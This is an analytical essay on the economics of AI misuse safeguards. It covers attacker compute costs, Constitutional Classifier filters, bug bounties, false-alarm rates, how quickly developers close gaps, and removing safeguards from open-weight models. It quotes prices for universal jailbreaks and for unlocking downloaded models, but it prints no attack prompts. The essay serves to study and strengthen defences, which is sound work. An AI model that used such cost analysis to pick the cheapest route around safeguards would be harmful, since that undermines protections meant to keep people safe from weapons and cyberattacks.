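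When Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. But people sometimes disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. A common scale might help. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use.

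### Counting the attacker's computing

A success rate doesn't measure how hard the attacker had to work. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies immediately and the other on the tenth attempt. In a test that allows ten attempts, the success rate is 100% for both, although the second took ten times the effort. Specialists in older branches of computer security avoid this problem by measuring a work factor, the amount of computation needed to break a system.

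Ehghaghi and colleagues propose the same for language models. They count the arithmetic operations an attack uses, including those of any other model the attacker uses. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a 250-token answer from a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 3.5 trillion operations. They calculate how many operations an attack uses before it succeeds on half of the requests.

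The testers tried three attack methods on small open-weight models. The table compares the method that used the least computing with the one that used the most, on three sizes of one model. It gives computing in trillions of operations, with the success rate after ten attempts in brackets.

| Parameters | Cheapest method | Most expensive method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8.2 (99%) | 20.0 (99%) |
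| 3 billion | 13.4 (98%) | 173.7 (81%) |
| 7 billion | 22.8 (94%) | 399.7 (73%) |

With the method that uses the least computing, success rates are nearly the same across the three models, but the largest takes nearly three times as much computing to break as the smallest. With the method that uses the most computing, it takes 20 times as much. A developer who tested only with the second method would greatly overestimate how much protection size gives, because a sensible attacker would use the first. Much of the increase may also have little to do with safety, since the largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest and needs more computing to answer any prompt.

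Safety training had mixed effects. On a model with 4 billion parameters, it raised the computing needed for a successful attack by 16% under the least compute-intensive method and 43% under another. But under the most compute-intensive method, attacks reached a 50% success rate within ten attempts only after the safety training. In a different family of models, the finished version took half as much computing to break under the least compute-intensive method as a version from an earlier stage of training. A developer who measures robustness only once during training could easily miss such a decline.

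The main advantage of counting operations is that the unit doesn't change. If the cost to break a model falls from $100 to $50 in a year, its safeguards may have weakened or computing may have become cheaper, and the number of operations would show which. But none of the models in the study had more than 8 billion parameters, and even the slowest runs took only about three minutes of one graphics processor's time per request, which costs 10 cents at $2 an hour. Outsiders also can't count operations inside a leading hosted model, because they usually don't know its size. For those models, FAR.AI's price per request is probably the best available measure.

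### Whether bypassed models give worse answers

A jailbreak is of little use if it makes the model's answers wrong. Researchers in 2025 found that some jailbreaks reduce a model's accuracy, and called this loss the "jailbreak tax". Even a small loss at each step can make a long task much more likely to fail. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time normally and 90% of the time when jailbroken. Its chance of getting all ten right falls from 60% to 35%. Someone who can spot a wrong step can ask again, so the loss mostly affects novices.

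But the tax seems to fade as models improve. Timm and colleagues cite 2026 research that found it disappears in more capable models, and they conclude that developers can't rely on it for safety. AISI's results are consistent with this: its universal jailbreaks extracted answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. According to Penligent, the jailbreaks AISI found for GPT-5.6 also didn't seem to reduce the model's performance on hacking benchmarks. If this holds generally, the tax offers the least protection in the most capable models, which could also do the most damage.

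FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct, so some of its universal jailbreaks may produce detailed but incorrect answers. Grok and Gemini could be somewhat less dangerous than the counts suggest, but this would hardly account for the difference between hundreds of jailbreaks and none.

### What the prices leave out

The $58 for Grok covers requests to the model, but not the toolkit that generates the attacks and scores the answers. Suppose such a toolkit takes an engineer 500 hours to build at $50 an hour. The first jailbreak then costs $25,058, and each later one costs $58. If AI cuts the cost of building the toolkit to a tenth, the first jailbreak costs $2,558, but later ones still cost $58.

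So cheaper coding mainly lowers the cost of attack tools, which these tests omit. Even if FAR.AI repeated its test next year and got the same prices, attackers might have gained a lot because more of them could afford the tools. Developers can use similar tools to find weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before and around the release of GPT-5.6.

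The prices also leave out the risk of being caught. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts, and a provider might well notice an ordinary user who tried anything similar. In the earlier example, 1,750 requests cost $87.50. If the provider closes an account after 50 suspicious requests, the attacker needs 35 accounts, which at $20 each cost $700, eight times as much as the requests. A 1% chance of a punishment that the attacker would pay $100,000 to avoid adds another $1,000. These numbers are invented, and a group working for a foreign government could probably ignore the risk of punishment. But for many people, the accounts and the legal risk could easily cost more than the search.

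Other attackers can spend less than these prices. Someone with only three questions doesn't need a universal jailbreak, and others can copy a published one or switch to a weaker model.

None of these tests measures how long a jailbreak lasts, which affects whether selling one is profitable. The seller in the earlier example clears $400 a week before development costs. If each new jailbreak costs $58 and the AI developer blocks it after a week, the seller makes $342 a week. If the developer blocks each one within a day, replacements cost $406 a week and the seller loses money. A jailbreak that cost $14,200 would have to keep working for 36 weeks for the seller to make a profit.

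## What safeguards cost to build and run

Developers publish some figures on their safeguards, mainly for computing, rewards for outside testers and the share of requests refused. They publish much less about staff. Anthropic has given the most detail, in two papers on filters it calls Constitutional Classifiers.

### From a written policy to a filter

A Constitutional Classifier begins as a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules for what the filter should block and allow. In a chemical weapons example from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the filter should allow explanations of high-school chemistry but block help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals.

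The researchers then have a model without refusal training write requests on every topic in the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software produces more examples by translating these, rewording them and combining them with known jailbreaks, and a model generates further attacks. After adding a large amount of harmless text, the researchers train one filter to screen requests and another to screen answers. The second filter checks each answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. To cover a new danger, the company edits the rules and repeats the process, without having people write and label thousands of new examples.

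The first prototype was very hard to break but refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, which made it useless as a product. For the next version, the researchers expanded the list of harmless topics, adjusted the filters' thresholds and built the filters from a smaller model. This version blocked 95% of test jailbreaks and added 23.7% to computing costs. It also refused an extra 0.38% of conversations, though that figure is rough because it represents only 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled.

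### How the computing bill fell

The older filters judged requests and answers separately, so they could miss harm that was visible only in the two together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with a single filter that reads the whole exchange. Testers found serious weaknesses less than half as often, but the new filter cost 50% more to run.

The researchers then had a cheaper filter screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the total, to the good filter. Suppose the good filter costs $3 per thousand exchanges and the cheaper one $1. Screening a thousand exchanges would cost $3 with the good filter alone and $1.30 with the two in sequence. Building the good filter from a newer model also cut its cost to about a third of what it had been.

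The final design replaces the first-stage filter with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while writing its answer. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs an estimated 377,000 operations per token. A small separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The probe passes 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and that classifier accounts for nearly all the remaining computation.

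| System | Computing, relative to the older filters | Serious weaknesses per million test requests | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then good filter | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then good filter | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

There is much better evidence that the safeguards became cheaper than that they became stronger. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in 198,000 attempts. At the older filters' rate, they would have expected to find about four, but there was still about a one in nine chance of finding one or none.

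The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop by comparing the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the early sample. The drop is about a third when the baseline is the older filters on live traffic.

Anthropic puts the computing added by the 2026 filters at roughly 1% for traffic on its Claude Opus 4.0 model, down from 23.7% for the 2025 filters. If a provider spends $100 million a year on computing to run such a model, the 2025 filters would add $23.7 million and the 2026 filters about $1 million. The $22.7 million saved would pay for 45 researchers at $500,000 each. A provider that spends $1 million a year would save only $227,000, less than half the cost of one researcher. If the new design costs $2 million to develop, it pays for itself within a year only at companies that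 spend more than $8.8 million a year on computing.

Smaller companies can copy the published design, and AI agents should make this cheaper. But a company that builds its product on someone else's hosted model normally can't install a probe, because it can't access the model's internal activations. Safeguards would also add a higher percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model, since the full classifier costs the same whichever model it protects.

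Better design produced this reduction. Cheaper coding contributes only if it lets researchers try more designs. Other companies may not have achieved the same reduction. OpenAI reported in late 2025 that safety reasoning, in which a model checks outputs against a detailed policy, had used up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches, which adds up to 19% to the computing used for everything else. OpenAI's figure covers images and video as well as text, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 1%.

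A developer can also save on development by having a model read the written policy each time it checks content, instead of training a classifier. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard for this purpose but warns that it can be slow and need a lot of computing power. For a busy service, the extra running cost could soon exceed the savings on training. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can also be more accurate.

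### Paying people to break things

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack its prototype filters, offering up to $15,000 per report, and about 183 took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they worked 4,720 hours (interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic paid them $95,000 in total, or about $20 an hour, compared with the $108 calculated earlier for a top-paid tester at the UK AI Security Institute. A company can buy labour cheaply through bounties because it pays mainly for success, and most attempts fail.

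A public challenge in February 2025 cost another $55,000 in prize money. It attracted 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams shared the money, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

Rewards have since risen. Anthropic's top payment reached $35,000 during the tests of its newer filters. Testers attacked the last of these filters for about 1,736 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology and chemistry, and in July OpenAI doubled its reward for a biology jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI pays more for conventional security flaws, up to $172,000 for an exceptional one (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Independent contests also pay for jailbreaks,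 and Gray Swan's offers $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

These sums are small compared with the cost of computing. The $95,000 that Anthropic paid its first testers is 0.4% of the $23.7 million in the example above. Automated testing can cost more than human testing. OpenAI used 700,000 hours of processor time to search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, which would have cost $1.4 million if it ran on graphics processors at $2 an hour.

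Developers still need human testers, because automated tests tend to resemble the examples that trained the filter. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a company relying on automated tests alone may build a filter that does well only on those tests. Human testers also come across faults outside the filter. One attack on Anthropic's prototype looked like a universal jailbreak until the company found a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the filter had detected harm.

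AI can also make outside testing more expensive, because it makes reports easy to write and someone still has to work out which ones describe a real flaw. GitHub, the code-hosting company, reorganised its bug bounty programme after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

### A hundred false alarms for each real one

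Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter mostly stops harmless ones. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful and the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests it will flag about 100 harmless ones and at most one harmful one. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f its false alarm rate, then the share of flags that are correct is

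ch / (ch + f(1 − h)).

With these numbers, about 1% of flagged requests are harmful, even if the filter catches every harmful request. Halving the false alarm rate would still leave 50 harmless requests flagged for each harmful one. To flag only one harmless request for each harmful one, the filter's false alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.001%.

False alarms make human review expensive, but AI can greatly reduce the cost if the company accepts missing some more harmful requests. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, and its filter flags all 1,000 harmful ones along with about 100,000 harmless ones. If a person spends two minutes on each flag, the company needs about 420 reviewers working eight-hour days. If an AI system first discards 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones, 25 reviewers are enough, but they never see 50 of the harmful requests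 each day.

Staffing figures are scarce. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cyber safeguards in the month before launch by moving people from other teams. It was also creating a team to watch for reported jailbreaks around the clock. The company gives no headcount for either. Staffing one desk for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, allowing for holidays. At $200,000 each, they would cost $1 million a year, as much as the computing for the new filters in the earlier example.

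### Who pays for a wrong refusal

Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, the refusals fall mostly on people who work near dangerous subjects. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the model's general release by weeks or months. The company spent several weeks rewriting the rules with advice from experts, then retrained the filter. The number of biology requests that the service diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Even then, Anthropic did not consider the model usable for professional biology research or drug development.

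Customers lose less when a request is diverted to a weaker model than when it is refused, since the weaker model can often answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company charges for certain requests that its filters block before the model answers, including those in biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It doesn't charge for requests blocked at that stage in cybersecurity, where false alarms are more common. Charging for blocked requests makes searching for jailbreaks more expensive without any change to the filter, because most requests in such a search fail. But honest customers also pay when the filter blocks them by mistake.

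Hiding safeguards is another way for developers to save money while leaving customers worse off. Fable 5 originally restricted some AI development work without notifying users when it did so. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust, while hidden ones can be narrower and released sooner. After complaints, the company apologised and made the restrictions visible. It told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms while it refined the filters.

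### What people still have to decide

Of the costs described so far, AI most reduces the cost of writing test attacks, producing training examples and sorting flags. It can also speed up repair, because a developer can use it to generate examples of a new attack and retrain the filter on them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that looks for weaknesses in the company's browser agent so that staff can fix them before criminals find them.

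Choosing what to allow is harder to automate. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. Writing ransomware is prohibited, and fixing a known flaw is benign. Writing a program that exploits a flaw falls between them, because professional testers do it with the owner's permission and criminals do it without. Both may send the same request, and more training examples can't help tell them apart because the missing information is about the user. Fable 5 is meant to block such work until Anthropic has better ways of limiting access to people it trusts.

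Even with perfect information, someone must decide how many harmless requests to block in order to stop one more harmful request. Anthropic calls the harmless material it deliberately blocks a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company would still have to choose the size of this margin if filters became cheaper, but a more accurate filter makes the choice easier because the margin affects fewer honest users.

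### How quickly developers close gaps

On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government placed export controls on it after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past its cyber safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. By June 30 it had a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The repair took no more than about 18 days, including time spent reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. However, the new filter also blocked more of customers' harmless coding requests.

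OpenAI has fixed some weaknesses faster. A US government testing centre broke into ChatGPT Agent about half the time by combining ordinary software flaws with an attack on the AI itself. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Aurascape, a security company, reported another weakness in the product on August 4, 2025, and OpenAI patched it within two weeks. Both cases involved the software around the model, which is probably easier to repair than a filter's classification errors.

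Fixing a whole class of attacks takes longer than patching a single jailbreak. Anthropic published its first Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025 and the redesigned system a year later. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have patched the exact jailbreaks in wide circulation, so they mostly used adapted versions. They succeeded against Grok and Gemini, which suggests that patching the exact wording of a jailbreak leaves much of the problem in place.

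The seller in the earlier example, who clears $400 a week before development costs, would earn about $1,030 from a gap that stayed open for 18 days and $57 from one that closed in a day. But the repair times above leave out the time before anyone reported the gap, and companies are more likely to publicise their quick repairs than their slow ones. Cheap automated testing could help most by helping developers find gaps sooner.

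### Why a developer may spend too little

Some companies leave out protections that their rivals already use. Timm and colleagues found weaknesses that they argue developers could have prevented by using publicly described methods that other companies run in production. If a filter adds only 1% to the computing bill, the cost of computing is unlikely to be the main obstacle to using it.

A developer bears only part of the harm from misuse, as in the earlier example from Gordon and Loeb's model, and strict filters can drive customers to a competitor. Suppose a company has $300 million in annual revenue and spends $100 million on computing. A filter adds $1 million in computing and drives away customers who bring in 1% of revenue, for a total cost of $4 million. Misuse does $50 million of harm a year without the filter and half that with it. The filter is clearly worth having for society because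 it prevents $25 million of harm, but if the company bears only a tenth of the harm, it saves $2.5 million and loses $1.5 million overall.

At the old overhead of 23.7%, the same filter would have cost $26.7 million, more than the harm it prevented. Cheaper computing has made the filter worthwhile for society, but the company would still lose money by installing it. If every competitor had to install an equally strict filter, few customers would have a reason to leave, so the cost would fall towards $1 million and the company would profit. Anthropic has called for strong regulation that applies equally to all developers of leading models. It has a commercial interest in such rules because its rivals would have to pay costs that it already pays, but the economic argument for them doesn't depend on its motives.

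The suspension of Fable 5 shows that a safeguard failure can also hurt the developer. Anthropic lost the use of its newest general model for over two weeks, although it found in its own tests that weaker models could do everything the reported bypass had unlocked. If other companies expect similar treatment, they have a strong reason to spend more on safeguards. But such a penalty depends on someone finding the weakness and telling the government, and outsiders can't easily judge how well a company has protected its models. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks in 2025, but the *Second key update* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes that outsiders struggle to verify whether companies keep these commitments.

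## How weaker and downloadable models limit what safeguards can achieve

A safeguard protects one model, but someone who wants to misuse AI can choose among many. If the best-defended model is too expensive to break, they can use a less protected one that is good enough for the task. Spending more on the first model's safeguards won't stop them.

Suppose that, for a particular task, bypassing a model's safeguards costs b and running the model costs u. A misuser who knows all the prices pays the lowest b + u among the models that can do the task. Better safeguards on one model raise this price only if that model was the cheapest choice, and only up to the total cost of using the next cheapest.

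### Two models and a thousand misusers

In a hypothetical example, it costs $300 to break and run the best model and $200 to break and run a weaker one. A thousand people would each pay up to $1,000 to misuse AI. Of these, 900 want help with easier tasks that both models can do, and 100 with harder tasks that only the best model can do. The table shows how many go ahead when one or both models become much harder to break.

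| Cost to break rises to $14,000 for | People who go ahead with easier tasks | People who go ahead with harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 900 | 100 |
| The best model only | 900 | 0 |
| The weaker model only | 900 | 100 |
| Both models | 0 | 0 |

Raising the cost of misusing the best model from $300 to $14,000 does not affect the 900 misusers who pay $200 to use the weaker model, but it stops the other 100, who need the best model. If the harder tasks are also the most dangerous, those 100 people may account for most of the potential harm, so the safeguard could be well worth its cost even though it does not affect most misusers.

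Real misusers don't know how hard it is to bypass every model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a person who is refused by one model and tries others until they find a weak one, give up or attract attention. Suppose one of four hosted models is weak, and the person tries them in random order with a 10% chance of being caught after each failure. They still have an 86% chance of reaching the weak model. A public ranking of safeguards improves their odds because they can start with the lowest-ranked model.

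### Hosted alternatives

The safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to bypass in every area FAR.AI tested except biology. In those areas, Anthropic and OpenAI can't raise the price of misuse by spending more on their own safeguards if Grok or Gemini does the task well enough, because an attacker can use one of those models instead. In biology, the price depends on models that FAR.AI didn't test.

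One such model is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found that its safeguards did not block hacking requests, but that it could not solve the hardest tasks in the test. It is therefore a cheap substitute for a leading model in moderately difficult hacking, but not in the most difficult.

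When a company fixes a weakness in a hosted model, everyone who relied on the weakness has to find an alternative, but the fix doesn't change copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### Unlocking a downloaded model

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Z.ai. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Vonk's commentary on the analysis, *Open weights, no brakes* (2026), says that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers at AISI similarly report in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards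 hardly impeded their tests of two other recent open-weight models.

Only one person has to pay the $1,200. If 1,000 others download the altered copy, the cost comes to $1.20 each.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, from January 2024 to early March 2026. It counted 3,471 original models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, and 8,164 compressed copies that are easier to run on ordinary computers. The counts are approximate because an AI model did the sorting.

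Altering a model required some knowledge of its internal workings until a new tool automated the job in November 2025. People uploaded about 89 altered originals a month before the tool appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The tool's author may or may not have used AI to write it, but the episode illustrates what happens when a bypass becomes much easier to develop.

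Use of altered models began accelerating before the tool existed. New public programs built on them rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. 10a Labs links the acceleration to a service that made models much easier to install. Easier production nearly quadrupled the supply of altered models, but easier installation seems to have increased demand more. Of the 1,643 programs in the study, 10a Labs classified a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

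Deleting altered models from one site accomplishes little. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies in other people's accounts, and those copies would remain if the producer disappeared. A single account made 936 of the copies in the study, and its models are no longer on Hugging Face. The other 89% of the copies are still there, along with any on other sites or private disks.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 models without safeguards on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. One model accounted for 20 million of these. The number of people involved must be far smaller than the number of downloads, because a single user or program may download the same model many times. *The ATOM Report* (2026) recorded more than 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 prominent open models. Although the two studies cover different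 models and periods, together they suggest that altered models make up a small share of open-weight use but are not rare.

### How many months behind

An unlocked model can replace a hosted one only if it is capable enough. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that a publicly available hosted model had first matched the score of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days before the comparison date of December 3, 2026. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, the lag was 177 days. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on November 4, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open-weight model came out.

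The lag seems to be longer for hacking. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with earlier hosted models. In July, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across a range of subjects.

The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make their models look better than they are. Private tests probably better predict how a model will handle a misuser's task, since that task is unlikely to appear in a public benchmark.

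The lag between hosted and open-weight models limits how long a hosted safeguard can protect a particular ability. Suppose it costs $14,000 to get past the safeguards on a new hosted model, and six months later an open-weight model with the same ability appears that costs $1,200 to unlock. Misusing that ability costs $14,000 during the first six months and $1,200 after that, or almost nothing once somebody shares an unlocked copy. Making the hosted safeguard ten times stronger would not lengthen the six months. If the lag shrank to three months, the same safeguard would protect the ability for half as long. Cheaper software can therefore help a developer build a stronger safeguard without making its protection last any longer.

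Hosted models keep improving too, so their safeguards continue to protect capabilities that open-weight models lack. If the length of the tasks that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as recent measurements suggest, a hosted model with a six-month lead over open-weight models can finish tasks about three times as long. With a three-month lead, it can finish tasks 1.8 times as long. Someone who needs more than the best open-weight model can offer still has to bypass a hosted model's safeguards.

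Defenders can also use the time before other models catch up. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, GLM-5.3 was nearly as good at exploiting a known browser flaw. It built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A few months is long enough to repair a lot of software, though not the systems of organisations that install updates late. A delay of that length helps much less against a biological threat if the defence is a vaccine that takes years to develop.

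*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) questions how much the end of this window matters. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open-weight from the start, because little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. Lambert grew nervous after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, but did not abandon the argument. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and defenders have the same models. This is a reason to expect less harm from a given fall in price, but it doesn't affect the substitution argument, which concerns what misuse costs.

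### Costs that remain for the user

Unlocking a large model is cheaper than running it for long. GLM-5.3 is far too large for a home computer, with 753 billion parameters according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* notes that an earlier version, GLM-5.2, can run on eight H200s, which are expensive data-centre chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, all eight cost $576 a day, or about $17,500 a month. A criminal group could easily afford a few days, but a curious teenager probably couldn't or wouldn't bother.

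People who want to use their own computers have to accept a smaller model that lags further behind the best hosted ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best hosted models within a year. 10a Labs' data reflects the demand for small models, since 41% of the altered models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Output is also slower. At 20 tokens a second, a home machine needs about 14 hours to write a million tokens, and agents can use many millions on one task.

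Lower quality often just means more attempts. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is

c/p.

In the browser test, GLM-5.3 needed about 8.2 attempts per success and Mythos Preview about 7.3, so at the same price per attempt, each success would cost 12% more with GLM-5.3. But GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model and may well be cheaper to run. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, AISI calculated an average cost of $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, using the developers' advertised prices. At those prices, GLM-5.2 would cost less per success unless its success rate fell below 40% of Opus 4.6's.

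The formula breaks down when a model cannot do the task at all, because no number of attempts will help if p is zero. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. Repeated attempts also help only if the user can check the answers. A hacker can usually run the code to see whether it works, but someone with a chemistry question might have no safe way to test the answer.

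People who run a model privately also avoid the risk of being monitored. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that fear of monitoring limited attackers' use of hosted models, and that GLM-5.2 removed that fear. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. But if accounts and legal risk cost an attacker more than finding a jailbreak, as they easily could in the earlier example, avoiding them may be worth more than the rent on eight chips. A cheap hosted copy of the same open-weight model doesn't offer this advantage, because the company that runs it can keep records.

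### What a developer can do before releasing weights

A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so most of its useful decisions come before the release. One is to test how dangerous the model could become if someone modified it for misuse. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, describes retraining the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company did not consider highly dangerous. This suggests that the release gave misusers no capabilities beyond those o3 already had.

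A weakness of that comparison is that OpenAI could still monitor o3's users and improve its safeguards, but gave up both options for gpt-oss. If every developer compares its next open-weight model only with what is already available, many small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any single release looking irresponsible.

A developer can also delay releasing a model's weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's tests suggest the added controls had little effect, but the delay gave defenders two more weeks to prepare.

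Removing dangerous material from the training data is more promising because it changes what the model knows. In the substitution argument, this removes the model from the set that can do the task, rather than making it more expensive to break.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They first searched every document for words associated with dangerous biology, and more than 90% of documents passed immediately. In one version, a small classifier then filtered the rest so that ordinary biology could stay in. The classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors, which would cost roughly $5,800 at $2 per processor-hour.

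The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subjects and showed no loss of ability elsewhere. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on relevant text, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times as much retraining as the best earlier methods withstood, which usually failed within a few hundred steps. At about three-quarters of a word per token, 300 million tokens is more than 2,000 books' worth of text. Computing is cheap for a model this small, so an attacker's main obstacle would probably be finding that much specialist text.

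When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing information in the request, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. Another type of training helped against this, but none of the defences they tested withstood retraining combined with supplied information. The study also had limits. Its models were small, and a larger one might work out some of what the filter had removed. The researchers measured knowledge with a multiple-choice test on related but harmless biology.

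Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It can remove specialised facts that few honest users need, but hacking relies on the same skills as ordinary programming, so a developer who filtered out everything useful to an attacker would probably have a model nobody wanted to buy. Filtering also works only on future models. If an equally capable model that still contains the information can be downloaded, misusers can use that one, and the cost of misuse hardly changes.

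### A minimum for everyone

In the example with a thousand misusers, only raising the cost of bypassing both models' safeguards stopped the 900 people with easier tasks, which is the argument for a shared minimum standard. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards lists common jailbreak techniques. Under the standard, no known or easily found version of these techniques should reliably get a model to help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. Developers can meet it with existing defences. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems.

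If the makers of Grok and Gemini met the standard, the cheapest universal jailbreak among the four tested models might cost thousands of dollars instead of $58. That would be a large improvement at a modest cost. But Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure. The standard's first version leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which are among the most powerful.

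Open-weight models are a bigger problem. FAR.AI recommends that developers screen requests, answers and the model's reasoning, but a user who downloads the model can turn this screening off. A minimum safeguard standard for hosted models therefore raises the cost only of obtaining abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. The cost of obtaining other abilities is still the cost of using an unlocked open-weight model. Models from companies that ignore the standard limit its effect in the same way, provided they are capable enough.

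The US government has begun work on broader minimum standards. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of that month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, under voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. SpaceX owns the developer of Grok, so the six companies include the makers of all four models FAR.AI tested. If the standards cover safeguards against misuse, they could close much of the gap between those models.

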